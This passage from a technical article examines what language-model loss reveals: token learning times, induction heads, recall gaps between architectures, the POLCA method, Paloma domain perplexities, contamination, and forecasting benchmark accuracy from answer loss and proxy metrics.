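Along the second and third axes, the "time" in the formula is the amount of data or of computation per token, so each curve connects separately trained models. The largest models were each trained on only 10 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards. On all three axes, the distribution of learning times had a long tail close to a power law, and the formula reproduced how fast the aggregate loss fell. A further check used a dense network of 19 million parameters, which uses all its parameters on every token, unlike the 290-million-parameter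 model. Across four combinations of training text and tokenizer, the formula explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variance in how fast this network's aggregate loss fell.

The learning times also agree with common sense about which tokens are hard. Models learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, and tokens that a few preceding words are enough to predict earlier than tokens that need hundreds. They learned tokens from books, papers and general web text first, then those from mathematics and factual text, then those from reasoning, question answering and code. A late learning time doesn't imply a high final loss. Code was in the last group here, but Chinchilla's loss per byte on code was about half its loss on web pages.

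### What the sigmoid assumes

Some of the agreement follows from the method, because if the sigmoids fit the tokens well, their mean must fit the aggregate loss. Replacing the individual pulses with an average one is the informative step. It works when the drops are short compared with the whole run and late drops are not systematically larger or smaller than early ones. Under those conditions, the exact shape of the pulse hardly matters. The close match is therefore good evidence that learning times determine the shape of the aggregate curve, but weaker evidence that each token's loss follows a sigmoid.

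Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid to extract the main event from a noisy curve and don't claim that learning is exactly logistic. The fit assumes that each token's loss has one main drop, which is symmetric and lies between two plateaus. If the loss drops twice, the fit must merge the two drops or miss one. If it declines slowly throughout training, the fit still gives a learning time, but with a small λ. The many sample curves they print show clear drops, but they chose those tokens for their strong signal. The fluctuating tokens found in earlier studies suggest many others look messier. Wang and colleagues have published a million of the curves, so others can check this.

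The long tail of learning times also needs an explanation. Wang and colleagues sketch one based on the hierarchy of language. If the number of patterns grows by a constant factor with each level of complexity, and the frequency of each pattern shrinks by another constant factor, then the number of patterns with a given frequency follows a power law. If the time to learn a pattern also grows by a constant factor per level, learning times will have a long tail too. This seems plausible, but they assumed the constant factors and did not measure them.

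### Training on what the model is about to learn

If learning times reflect real properties of the data, they should help speed up training. Wang and colleagues trained a reference model with 290 million parameters and estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens. A model predicts each token from all the text before it, so they could not pick out single tokens for extra training. Instead they scored each training sample by the share of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They sorted the samples into ten groups by score, then resumed training at step 2,000 with more text from the highest groups and less from the lowest. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

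In a second version, they predicted each sample's future loss from its earlier losses and repeatedly shifted training towards the samples whose loss they expected to fall most. This made training about 1.12 times as fast over a run of 5 billion tokens. The predictions used power laws fitted to whole samples, so the speedup doesn't depend on the sigmoid.

The cause of the speed-up is clearer in an artificial task, where a small network learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions of different lengths. Moving 10% of the sampling probability to examples the network was due to learn next made it reach a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. The drops in loss came earlier but were no steeper. The order in which the network learned the examples was also fairly stable. The examples' ranks in that order had a correlation of 0.87 between two runs with different mixtures of easy and hard examples.

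These experiments show that learning times predict which text will lower the loss soonest. They don't show what the model learns from that text, because they group tokens only by when their loss drops, and two tokens can have the same learning time for unrelated reasons.

### Loss early and late in the context

Grouping tokens by position says more about what a model does. Later tokens in a text are easier to predict on average, because more text comes before them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this to define an in-context learning score:

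score = average loss on the 500th token − average loss on the 50th token

A score of −0.4 nats means that the model typically assigns the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it assigns the 50th. The choice of these two positions was somewhat arbitrary, but other choices reportedly led to the same conclusions.

The score improved suddenly early in training in every transformer they studied that had more than one layer. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. Its attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current position.) At the same point, the training loss showed a small bump, and a kind of attention head they call an induction head appeared in the network.

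An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. If "Ramsay" followed "Mrs" earlier and the current token is "Mrs" again, the head raises the probability of "Ramsay". In the simplest case, this takes two heads in different layers. The first records at each position which token came just before. The induction head uses these records to find the position after the earlier "Mrs" and copies the token there. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training.

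The two changes could have happened together by coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. When they altered the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different point in training, the improvement in the score moved with them. When they disabled induction heads in small models, much of the in-context learning disappeared. They consider the causal evidence strong for small attention-only models. For large models they have mostly correlations, and they hypothesize that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning there. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a serious rival candidate, function-vector heads.

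The score measures only the difference between the losses at the two positions. A model with losses of 3.0 and 2.6 nats therefore has the same score as one with 2.4 and 2.0, although the second predicts much better at both. Olsson and colleagues also acknowledge that the score doesn't isolate any specific behaviour. Later tokens may be easier to predict because a name recurs, because the topic has become clear or because the model has picked up the author's style. To separate these causes, one has to select tokens by what predicting them requires.

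### Tokens that require recall

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) did this for recall from earlier text, to find out why some architectures without attention still had a slightly higher loss than transformers. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. The alternatives they studied, gated convolutions, combine earlier tokens using patterns that are largely fixed after training, and need less computation.

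Researchers trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data, then searched the validation data for tokens that a model could predict from earlier text. Their rule selects the second token of any pair that has already appeared in the same passage, such as a surname after a first name. It excludes pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, since a model may have memorised those. The rule selects 6.4% of all tokens.

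| Model | Loss on all tokens (nats) | Loss on recall tokens | Loss on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 125 million parameters | 2.40 | 0.77 | 2.52 |
| Hyena, 158 million | 2.45 | 1.61 | 2.51 |
| RWKV, 169 million | 2.45 | 1.74 | 2.51 |

The aggregate losses of the transformer and Hyena, a gated convolution, differ by only 0.05 nats, but on recall tokens the transformer gives the correct token a typical probability of 46%, against 20% for Hyena. That is a difference of 0.84 nats. Since recall tokens make up 6.4% of all tokens, they contribute 0.054 nats to the aggregate gap, enough to account for all of it. Hyena is marginally better on other tokens. Across the gated convolutions, recall tokens explained 82% of the gap with the transformer on average. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on these tokens than a transformer with 70 million.

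Arora and colleagues then tested the diagnosis by changing the architecture. Adding attention at the positions of repeated pairs, in fewer than 10% of the layers, gave a simple gated convolution a lower overall loss than the transformer. This result makes their case much stronger than the correlation alone. However, the rule for finding recall tokens is only approximate, because it misses cases where the earlier wording was different and includes some repeated pairs that a model could have predicted without the earlier text.

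Later work has mostly found similarities between architectures. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 checkpoints of transformers, RWKV models and Mamba models (another alternative to the transformer) on more than 110,000 tokens. How common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it and how close its meaning is to the context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' behaviour at the word level. All the models also went through the same phases, in which their predictions came to match the statistics of longer and longer word sequences. These findings are consistent with the recall gap, because two models can agree closely on nearly all tokens and still differ greatly on 6% of them. For the same reason, average perplexity can be a poor guide to how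 well a model uses a long document.

### Addition and the missing carry

In the recall analysis, the researchers knew which skill they were looking for. If learning times reveal skills, researchers might also be able to find skills without naming them first, by grouping tokens whose losses fall at the same time. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tested this in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, using a task where they knew the right answer.

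They trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers and write the sum as four digits, so the answer to 457 + 286 is 0743. Each digit requires adding the two digits above it, and some also require adding a 1 carried from the column to the right. In this example, the tens digit (5 + 8 + 1 = 14) and the hundreds digit (4 + 2 + 1 = 7) need a carried 1, but the ones digit does not.

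They recorded the loss on 5,000 answer digits throughout training, then used a clustering program to group digits with similar curves. The groups matched the position of the digit fairly well, because the network learned the four positions at different times. But the clustering hardly separated digits that had a carry from those that didn't. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the digits had one, while with random numbers a carry reaches the tens digit 45% of the time and the hundreds digit just under 50%.

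Their method for recovering the carry is POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). It treats the network's 9 million parameters as the coordinates of a point, which moves a little with every training step. Each movement can be split into components along different directions, as a walk north-east can be split into a northward and an eastward part. POLCA calculates how much each component changed the loss on each token.

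1. Every 200 steps, the program finds the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, at right angles to all the directions already chosen. (In mathematical terms, this is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, after removing the earlier directions.) This gives 50 directions. The researchers discard any along which the average loss rose over the whole of training.
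2. For each token x, direction b and interval between checkpoints, the program estimates the change in loss due to movement along b:

   change ≈ (slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b) + ½ × (curvature along b) × (distance moved along b)²

The curvature should be that of the loss on x itself, but computing it for every token would take too long, so the program estimates it from the curvature of the average loss.
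3. The program adds up these changes over time to get one curve for each pair of token and direction.
4. For each direction, the program drops the tokens whose loss rose along it (on average 2,361 of the 5,000) and clusters the curves of the rest.

Suppose the loss on a digit falls by 0.3 nats between two checkpoints. Movement along one direction may have lowered it by 0.5 while movement along another raised it by 0.2. The plain loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.3, not the two opposing changes.

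With the loss split in this way, the second direction gave a group in which 90% of the digits had a carry, and the best group over all directions reached 97%. That group contained about three quarters of the relevant carries, excluding digits the clustering program set aside as outliers. In over a third of the groups, the sharpest change came after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat. None of the groups made from plain loss curves had such a late change.

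The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because picking the best of many groups across dozens of directions gives it more chances to score well than picking the best from a single clustering. The choice of directions also mattered less for the carry than one might expect. Random directions still gave a group with 90% carries, though that group contained fewer carries, and only 3% of the groups showed late changes. Splitting the loss seems to be what recovers the carry, while the sharply curved directions help find learning late in training.

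Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Plain loss curves revealed only one simple group, the later pieces of nouns that the tokenizer had split. POLCA found groups for several grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Nobody has yet shown that POLCA works on large models, where the directions require a lot of computation and frequent checkpoints require a lot of storage.

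### Why a token is not a skill

The tens digit in 457 + 286 shows why plain token losses were not enough. At first the network might give each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.30 nats. Once it can add 5 and 8 but can't tell whether to carry, it should split its probability about evenly between 3 and 4, which brings the loss to 0.69. When it can also carry, the loss falls to nearly zero. The loss on this token therefore drops twice, once for each skill. A single sigmoid would mostly capture the first, larger drop, so its learning time would be a poor estimate of when the network learned to carry.

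Digits without a carry would go through the same stages, because a network that can't recognise a carry can't rule one out either. This is probably why the plain curves didn't separate the two kinds of digit.

A single skill can also help to predict many different tokens. Recall helps with surnames, technical terms and variable names in code, which have little in common except that they occurred earlier in the text. A model can also predict the same token in more than one way. It may copy a surname from earlier in the text, or predict it from the first name because the full name was common in the training data, and the loss on that token can be equally low either way.

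To attribute a fall in token loss to a skill, researchers therefore need to compare tokens that are alike except that predicting some of them requires the skill, such as tens digits with and without a carry. Even POLCA depended on knowing which tokens these were. Kangaslahti and colleagues could recognise the carry group because they had labelled every digit in advance. For Wikipedia they could label tokens only by part of speech, and most of what they found was grammar.

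## What does the loss on one domain or one task show?

Labelling individual tokens by skill takes a lot of work, and for most skills nobody has done it. Whole documents are easier to sort because they usually come with a label, such as a web address, subject heading or file extension. Researchers use these labels to divide held-out text into domains and measure the loss on each. They can also measure the loss on only the correct answers to a set of test questions, which is a more direct measure of capability.

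As with single skills, a domain affects the aggregate loss only in proportion to its share of the tokens.

### Paloma's 546 domains

In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) divided text from 16 sources into 546 domains of English and code, including 100 Reddit communities and 100 programming languages. They aimed for at least 100,000 tokens per domain, because perplexity measured on less text varies too much from sample to sample.

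They then trained six models with a billion parameters each on about 150 billion tokens. The models had different training corpora but the same tokenizer and training settings. Three of the corpora (C4, mC4 and Falcon RefinedWeb) contain only filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The other three add sources such as academic papers, code and Wikipedia.

The models trained only on Common Crawl did extremely badly on a few domains. The C4 model reached a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific preprints in the RedPajama collection, but only 14 on academic papers in Dolma, another collection. The two domains overlap in content, but the RedPajama version contains a lot of LaTeX, the markup language scientists use to write formulas. A perplexity of 391,171 is a loss of 12.9 nats per token. The tokenizer has about 50,000 entries, so a model that gave every entry the same probability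 would have had a loss of 10.8. To do worse than that, the C4 model must have put nearly all its probability on tokens that didn't come next. The mC4 and RefinedWeb models also did badly on Max, a programming language for music, with perplexities of 1,409 and 21,652.

Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the filters that cleaned the web pages had removed some kinds of text entirely. In models trained on more varied corpora, the gaps in loss between domains stayed stable during training, so a short run may be enough to predict which domains will have high loss with a given corpus.

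The method of averaging over domains makes a big difference. Magnusson and colleagues average the perplexities of the domains within each source. RedPajama has seven domains, so if the other six had a perplexity of 10, the average would be about 55,900. Averaging the losses and then taking the exponential would give 45. The average of perplexities is useful for detecting a very high perplexity in one domain, but the other six barely affect it.

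A high loss on a domain doesn't mean that a model lacks the knowledge that the domain's writers have. The C4 model could know as much physics as the others and still predict LaTeX poorly. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, and much of the difference between these domains came from length. Perplexity was high on Gab, a social network with short posts, and lower on long threads from the message board 4chan. Even within a domain, the average loss mostly reflects common strings. In one of the public Pythia models, 5% of the vocabulary accounted for about half of the total loss on web text.

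### The choice of held-out text

Which model has the lower overall loss depends partly on the mix of text in the test set. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 nats on web pages and 1.5 on code, while model B has 2.1 and 1.1. If the test set is 90% web pages and 10% code, A has the lower average loss, at 1.95 against 2.00. If it is half web pages and half code, B does, at 1.60 against 1.75. Paloma takes roughly equal amounts of text from most domains, so it gives Common Crawl much less weight than a typical training corpus does, and its overall figure favours models with varied training data.

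Ideally, developers would choose the text on which a low loss best predicts the abilities they want. Magnusson and colleagues ranked their six models by perplexity on each source and compared these rankings with the models' rankings on eight question sets. One set, HellaSwag, asks for the most sensible continuation of a description of an everyday scene. The rank correlation between perplexity and HellaSwag scores was −0.77 on C4 and 0.94 on RedPajama, so a lower loss on one of these texts went with better HellaSwag scores, while a lower loss on the other went with worse ones.

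These figures are too noisy to guide a choice. With six models, chance alone produces a rank correlation of 0.89 or more, in either direction, about 3% of the time. Magnusson and colleagues report 128 correlations, so we would expect about four that large by chance, and there are two. They also warn against reading much into the correlations, because the models' order on the same question set changed considerably from one checkpoint to the next.

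Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, had far more models to compare. They took 90 from a public leaderboard and measured the loss of each, in bits per byte, on pages from 9,841 websites. For every website j and a given benchmark, they calculated

γ(j) = Σ over pairs of models k and l of sign(error of k − error of l) × (rank of k's loss on j − rank of l's loss on j)

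where the error is the model's error on the benchmark and rank 1 is the lowest loss. Suppose models A, B and C make 20%, 30% and 40% errors. On a website where their losses rank 1, 2 and 3, the three pairs contribute 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. On a website where the ranks are 2, 3 and 1, they contribute 1 − 1 − 2 = −2. A high coefficient means that the models with low loss on the website are also the ones that do well on the benchmark. Using ranks keeps one extreme loss, like those in Paloma, from determining the result.

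Thrush and colleagues then held out a fifth of the models at a time and used only their losses to predict how they would rank on a benchmark. The predictions were mostly good, even for Mamba models, whose architecture differs from the transformer's. They were worse for models with unusual training data, such as Microsoft's Phi models or models trained on the output of GPT-4. Loss on web pages seems to predict ability best among models that learned from similar text.

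Such correlations might only reflect size, because larger models tend to have both lower losses and higher scores. Thrush and colleagues therefore tested the coefficients by using them to choose training data. They took websites with the highest coefficients until they had enough text, and used a simple classifier to extend the selection to individual pages. They then trained models with 160 million parameters on the selected text. Across eight benchmarks, their method had an average rank of 1.75 among seven methods, compared with 3.75 for no selection. Only a hand-built filter combined with a manual choice of language ranked better, at 1.375.

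In larger, preregistered experiments, the advantage depended on the pool of text. In a raw pool, the coefficients ranged from −0.07 to 0.32, and selecting text by them helped consistently. In a pool that others had already filtered carefully, the coefficients ranged only from 0.23 to 0.33, and selection did not help. After careful filtering, the loss on one website predicts benchmark scores about as well as the loss on another.

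### Contamination

If the training data contains copies of the test text, a model's loss on that text can fall without the model getting any better at predicting new text on the same subjects. Suppose 1% of the test tokens come from documents that a model has memorised, and its loss on them is 0.1 nats when it would otherwise be 2.0. The aggregate loss falls by 0.019 nats, about 40 times the effect of the one-in-10,000 skill discussed earlier. If 2.4% of the tokens were contaminated, the fall would equal the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla in the original scaling formula.

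To prevent this, Magnusson and colleagues searched the training corpora for paragraphs that also occur in the test text, and removed every training document that contained one. They ignored paragraphs of fewer than 13 words, because short phrases often match by coincidence. They also left code out of the search, because its lines are short and recur in many programs. The losses on the programming languages may therefore still be too low. Exact matching also misses paraphrases and translations.

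This method requires access to the training corpus. For public models with undisclosed training data, the best available precaution is to use text written after the model was trained, which is why Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a recent crawl. Thrush and colleagues used websites without this safeguard, and many of their 90 models had probably trained on some of the pages. This matters little for choosing training data, but some of the losses may reflect familiarity with the pages more than skill.

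Contamination is harder to notice when it affects the test questions themselves. A model that has memorised the answers has both a lower loss and a higher accuracy on those questions, so comparing the two measures doesn't expose the problem. Only testing the model on new questions can show that both were misleading.

### Answer loss

The most direct way to choose a relevant text is to use the answers to the task. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, give the model a question followed by the correct answer, and score only the tokens of the answer:

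answer loss = −log₂ q(correct answer | question) / (length of the answer in bytes)

In one HellaSwag question, a woman with a bucket is trying to bathe a reluctant dog. The correct continuation is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again, and the answer loss measures how improbable those words seemed to the model. (The prompt also includes five solved examples, which show the model the format.)

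Answer loss can show progress while accuracy is still at chance. Suppose the probability of the correct answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, while a wrong answer stays more probable. The total answer loss falls by 6.9 nats, but the model still chooses the wrong answer, so its accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy also varies a lot by chance. On 1,000 questions with four options each, random guessing gives 25% with a standard error of 1.4 points, so a model that has learned a few of the answers is hard to tell from one that has learned none.

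The question format matters too. Bhagia and colleagues mostly use what they call ranked classification, which measures the model's loss per byte on each option's text separately and counts the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options and the model has to pick a letter. Models with fewer than several billion parameters generally can't do this, even when they assign a sensible probability to the text of the answers.

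### From answer loss to accuracy

Bhagia and colleagues wanted to use small models to forecast the accuracy of two large ones, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. Training all 16 took 1% of the computation used to train the two large models.

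The forecast has two steps. The first predicts the answer loss from the number of parameters N and training tokens D, using the same form as the Chinchilla formula. The second converts the answer loss L into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here a is negative, so accuracy rises as the loss falls. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the second curve separately for each task, using about 1,400 checkpoints of the small models.

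For MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, the fitted loss is L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For the smaller target model, this is 0.21 + 0.09 + 0.45 = 0.75 bits per byte. The fitted curve for accuracy, 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62))), then gives 52%. At a very high loss it gives 26%, close to chance for four options. The published coefficients used here are rounded, and the unrounded forecast was within 0.6 points of the actual accuracy.

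The table below gives the forecast errors, in percentage points, for the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models. The last column gives the errors when the forecast uses the loss on C4 web pages instead of the answer loss.

| Task | Questions | Error using answer loss (7B, 13B) | Error using loss on C4 (7B, 13B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6, 0.3 | 1.1, 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2, 2.1 | 3.7, 4.7 |
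| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0, 10.0 | 1.0, 1.7 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2, 1.7 | 3.7, 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.6, 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1, 3.5 | 4.2, 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4, 11.1 | 0.9, 2.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2, 3.7 | 1.0, 5.1 |
| Average | | 3.8, 4.2 | 2.0, 3.5 |

The results are good for MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, but poor for the two ARC sets of school science questions. On those, the first step predicted an answer loss 7% to 16% too high, and the accuracy forecast was too low. Forecasting accuracy from N and D in a single step was much less accurate, with average errors of over 30 points.

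An error in the predicted loss changes the forecast more on some tasks than on others. On HellaSwag, the fitted curve is steep in the middle, so an error of 0.01 bits per byte there changes the forecast by about 2.3 points. On CommonsenseQA, the same error changes it by about half a point. That is why the CommonsenseQA forecast was only about 3 points off even though the predicted answer loss was 12% to 19% too low. The fit for that task also put the irreducible part of the loss at zero, which would be right only if a large enough model could predict the exact wording of every answer.

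Bhagia and colleagues try to tell in advance which tasks will be hard to forecast by measuring how much the answer loss of their largest small model fluctuates between its last ten checkpoints. Over ten tasks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in converting the 7-billion-parameter target's loss to accuracy. But the correlation depends heavily on Winogrande, which had the largest fluctuation and by far the largest error. Over the other nine tasks it is about 0.33, so fluctuation is worth checking but isn't a reliable warning.

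The last column of the table shows that, averaged over the eight tasks, loss on ordinary web pages gave better forecasts than answer loss. Answer loss did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and Bhagia and colleagues give these two more weight because small test sets are noisy. They also expect a general loss to work less well for tasks unlike web text. All their models used the same architecture and mixture of training data and differed only in scale. In such a family, almost any loss will fall as ability rises.

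The method fails for small models in the multiple-choice format. In both target models, accuracy at picking letters stayed at chance early in training, then rose rapidly on all tasks at about the same time. This happened after around 70,000 steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 for the 13-billion one. The relation between answer loss and accuracy no longer followed an S-shaped curve. Bhagia and colleagues could still forecast final MMLU accuracy to within half a point, but only by using checkpoints from the first half of the 7-billion model's training and the first quarter of the 13-billion model's. The simultaneous rise across tasks suggests that the models had learned how to answer with a letter. The answer loss doesn't measure that skill, because it is calculated from the text of the answers.

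### One question with four options

Even when the program scores the text of each option, the answer loss doesn't determine which option scores highest. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe the steps between the two in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The program converts the log-loss on the correct option to a probability, then divides it by the total probability of all the options, since the model could also have continued with something that isn't on the list. The model is right if the correct option has the largest share.

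This example uses the question "Which gas do plants absorb to make sugar?" and invented probabilities for a smaller model and two possible versions of a larger one. It leaves out the division by length because every option is a short name.

| | Smaller model | Larger model, case A | Larger model, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (correct) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Oxygen | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
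| Nitrogen | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Hydrogen | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Total for the four options | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Answer loss (nats) | 3.91 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Share of the correct option | 29% | 38% | 54% |
| Choice | Oxygen | Oxygen | Carbon dioxide |

In both cases the answer loss falls from 3.91 to 1.61 because the probability of the correct option grows tenfold. In case A the probability of "oxygen" also grows tenfold, and the model still chooses it. In case B the probability of "oxygen" grows much less, and the model gets the question right. The smaller model could also have been right with the same answer loss if it had given "oxygen" a probability of only 0.01.

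The reason becomes clear if we split the answer loss in two:

answer loss = −ln(total for the options) − ln(share of the correct option)

The first part falls when the model gets better at predicting the kind of answer needed, here the name of a gas. The second falls when it gets better at telling the correct option from the others. In case A, the first part accounts for 2.0 of the 2.3 nats and the second for 0.3. In case B, the amounts are 1.7 and 0.6. This also qualifies the claim that answer loss gives an early signal, because much of the early fall may come from learning what answers look like, which raises the probability of every option, right or wrong.

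With four options, the model is always right if the correct one has more than 50% of the probability, and always wrong if it has less than 25%. Between those values, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. If the correct option has 40%, for example, the model is right when the other three have 20% each, but wrong when one of them has the full 60%.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much predictability each stage costs, using five families of public models and twelve benchmarks. For every question, they calculated how closely the score rose with the amount of computation used in training. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. After the division by the total for the options, only about 40% did, and the correlations for accuracy were lower still. Most other combinations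 of benchmark and model family showed the same order. (One family, INCITE, looked slightly different from the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark questions had leaked into its training data.)

Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, a smoother measure, did not help. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each option's share of the probability and the share it would have in a perfect answer. It doesn't jump when the leading option changes, but it still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and it correlated with computation no better than the correct option's share did.

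Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the effects of the wrong options need not average out over a large benchmark, because shifting probability from one wrong option to another can change the answer to one question and have no effect on the next. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, as in case A. But for a given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

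The ladder's success on MMLU shows that the relation between answer loss and accuracy can still be regular on average. Within one family of models trained on the same data, the average relation held well enough to carry over to a model ten times larger. The relation is much looser for single questions, which Schaeffer and colleagues studied. Answer loss is therefore safer for forecasting the average accuracy of the next model in a family than for judging whether a model can answer a particular question.

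Bhagia and colleagues also tried to include the wrong options in their forecast by replacing the answer loss with a cross-entropy over all the options, calculated from the loss per byte on each. This predicted accuracy slightly better in the second step, but the complete forecasts were worse, with average errors of 5.1 and 5.3 points for the two target models, because the new measure hardly varies. If the right option has a loss of 0.90 bits per byte and the wrong one 0.98, the model chooses correctly, but the cross-entropy is 0.65, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. On PIQA, that small difference separated random guessing from an accuracy of 83%, so a tiny error in the first step became a large one in the second.

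### Weighting the tokens of a solution

Many important tasks require the model to write a long answer, such as a mathematical solution or a program, rather than choose from a list of options, and a single mistake may ruin it. One can still measure the loss on a reference solution, but the plain average gives each "therefore" as much weight as a token in the step that solves the problem. Lin and colleagues addressed a similar problem in training by selecting the useful tokens. The equivalent in evaluation is to weight tokens differently or replace the log-loss with another statistic.

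Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried 80 combinations. They pass an expert's solution through the model, record its predictions at every token and calculate

proxy metric = Σ w(t) × m(t) / Σ w(t)

where m(t) is a statistic of the prediction at token t and w(t) its weight. With the log-loss as the statistic and equal weights, this is the ordinary answer loss per token. Other statistics include the rank of the expert's token among the model's predictions, whether it is among the top one, two, three or five, and the entropy of the prediction. The weights can emphasise rare tokens, for example, or tokens where the model is uncertain. Since the model only reads the solution and writes nothing, one pass is enough for all 80.

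These statistics contain information that the log-loss lacks. Suppose a model gives the expert's token a probability of 40% at every position, for a loss of 0.92 nats per token. The expert's token always ranks first if the other 60% is spread over many tokens, but never if a single token has all of it. In the second case, a model that writes its most probable token would differ from the expert at the first token. As with the four gases, what the model does depends on how probability is divided among the alternatives.

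Patel and colleagues tested the idea on 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The six benchmarks covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming contests and general professional knowledge. Three large open-weight models wrote the solutions. Patel and colleagues chose the best statistics on four benchmarks and used them to rank the models on the other two. They did this for all 15 possible splits.

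| Method | Text the models read | Average rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log-loss | Web pages | 0.36 |
| rBridge | Expert solutions | 0.33 |
| Best single statistic | Expert solutions | 0.54 |
| Three statistics combined | Expert solutions | 0.78 |
| All 80 in a linear ranking | Expert solutions | 0.81 |

The low figure for web pages agrees with the point about the ladder. Once models differ in architecture, training data and post-training, the loss on general text is a poor guide to which model reasons better. The rBridge method, which Patel and colleagues attribute to Koh and colleagues, weights the answer loss by multiplying the log-loss on each token by the probability the expert model gave that token. Tokens for which the expert model had likely alternatives therefore count for less. rBridge's low score suggests that moving from web pages to relevant solutions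 isn't enough by itself, and that most of the gain came from the other statistics and from combining them.

The combinations also had an advantage over the two baselines, because Patel and colleagues fitted them to the actual scores of 60% of the models on four benchmarks. They then tested the combinations on new benchmarks, but with all 18 models, including the 60% used for fitting. Models that do well on one hard reasoning test also tend to do well on others, so part of the 0.81 may reflect general strength that was already evident from the known scores.

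No single statistic worked everywhere. Even the one chosen with full knowledge of all the scores reached only 0.62. The statistic chosen most frequently measured how often the model's top prediction matched the expert's token, with extra weight on rare tokens.

A different test used very small models to predict how 25 training corpora would rank when models with a billion parameters were trained on them and scored on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. With 4-million-parameter models, which take about 0.001% of the computation of the larger ones, the best statistic put over 85% of the pairs of corpora in the right order. This time the best statistic was how often the expert's token was among the model's top five, with extra weight on common tokens. It beat rBridge at almost every level of computation. Ranking the corpora by the small models' own benchmark accuracy took about 10,000 times as much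 computation to do equally well, because models that small score close to chance.

They also used the first 6% of a 7-billion-parameter model's training run to forecast its final accuracy on ten benchmarks. The average error was 2.4 points with their statistics and 5.9 with the loss on web pages. But results varied widely between benchmarks, and their method had the smallest error on only five of the ten. The forecasts all come from a single training run.

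### One correct solution among many

One objection to all these measures is that a reference solution is only one of many correct ones. A model that would solve the problem differently may give the expert's words a low probability. As we saw earlier, the total log-loss on a solution can correspond to a probability of two in a billion even when the model nearly always succeeds.

The problem is smaller than those odds suggest, because the model predicts each token from the expert's earlier words. If the expert begins with a substitution where the model would have drawn a diagram, that choice adds to the loss once. The model then predicts the rest of the solution given the substitution, which leaves little freedom in many of the remaining steps. Suppose a 200-token solution has five places where four continuations are equally good, and a model gives each of them 25%. Those five choices add 6.9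 nats to the total loss, or 0.035 nats per token.

This added loss differs between models, so unlike the irreducible loss, it affects comparisons. A model that had learned to write like the expert might assign 70% probability to the expert's choice at each of the five places, and its loss would be 0.026 nats per token lower without its being any more capable. That difference could easily decide a close comparison. The effect also gives an unfair advantage to models trained on text that the expert model wrote.

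Patel and colleagues reduce the problem in several ways but do not remove it. They average over three experts, so no single style decides the result. They check whether the expert's token is among the model's top five, so a model that slightly prefers another wording still gets full credit. They use only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, which worked better than using all of it, perhaps because the approach is usually settled by then. But they keep solutions that reach a wrong answer, so a model also gets some credit for following an expert's mistakes.

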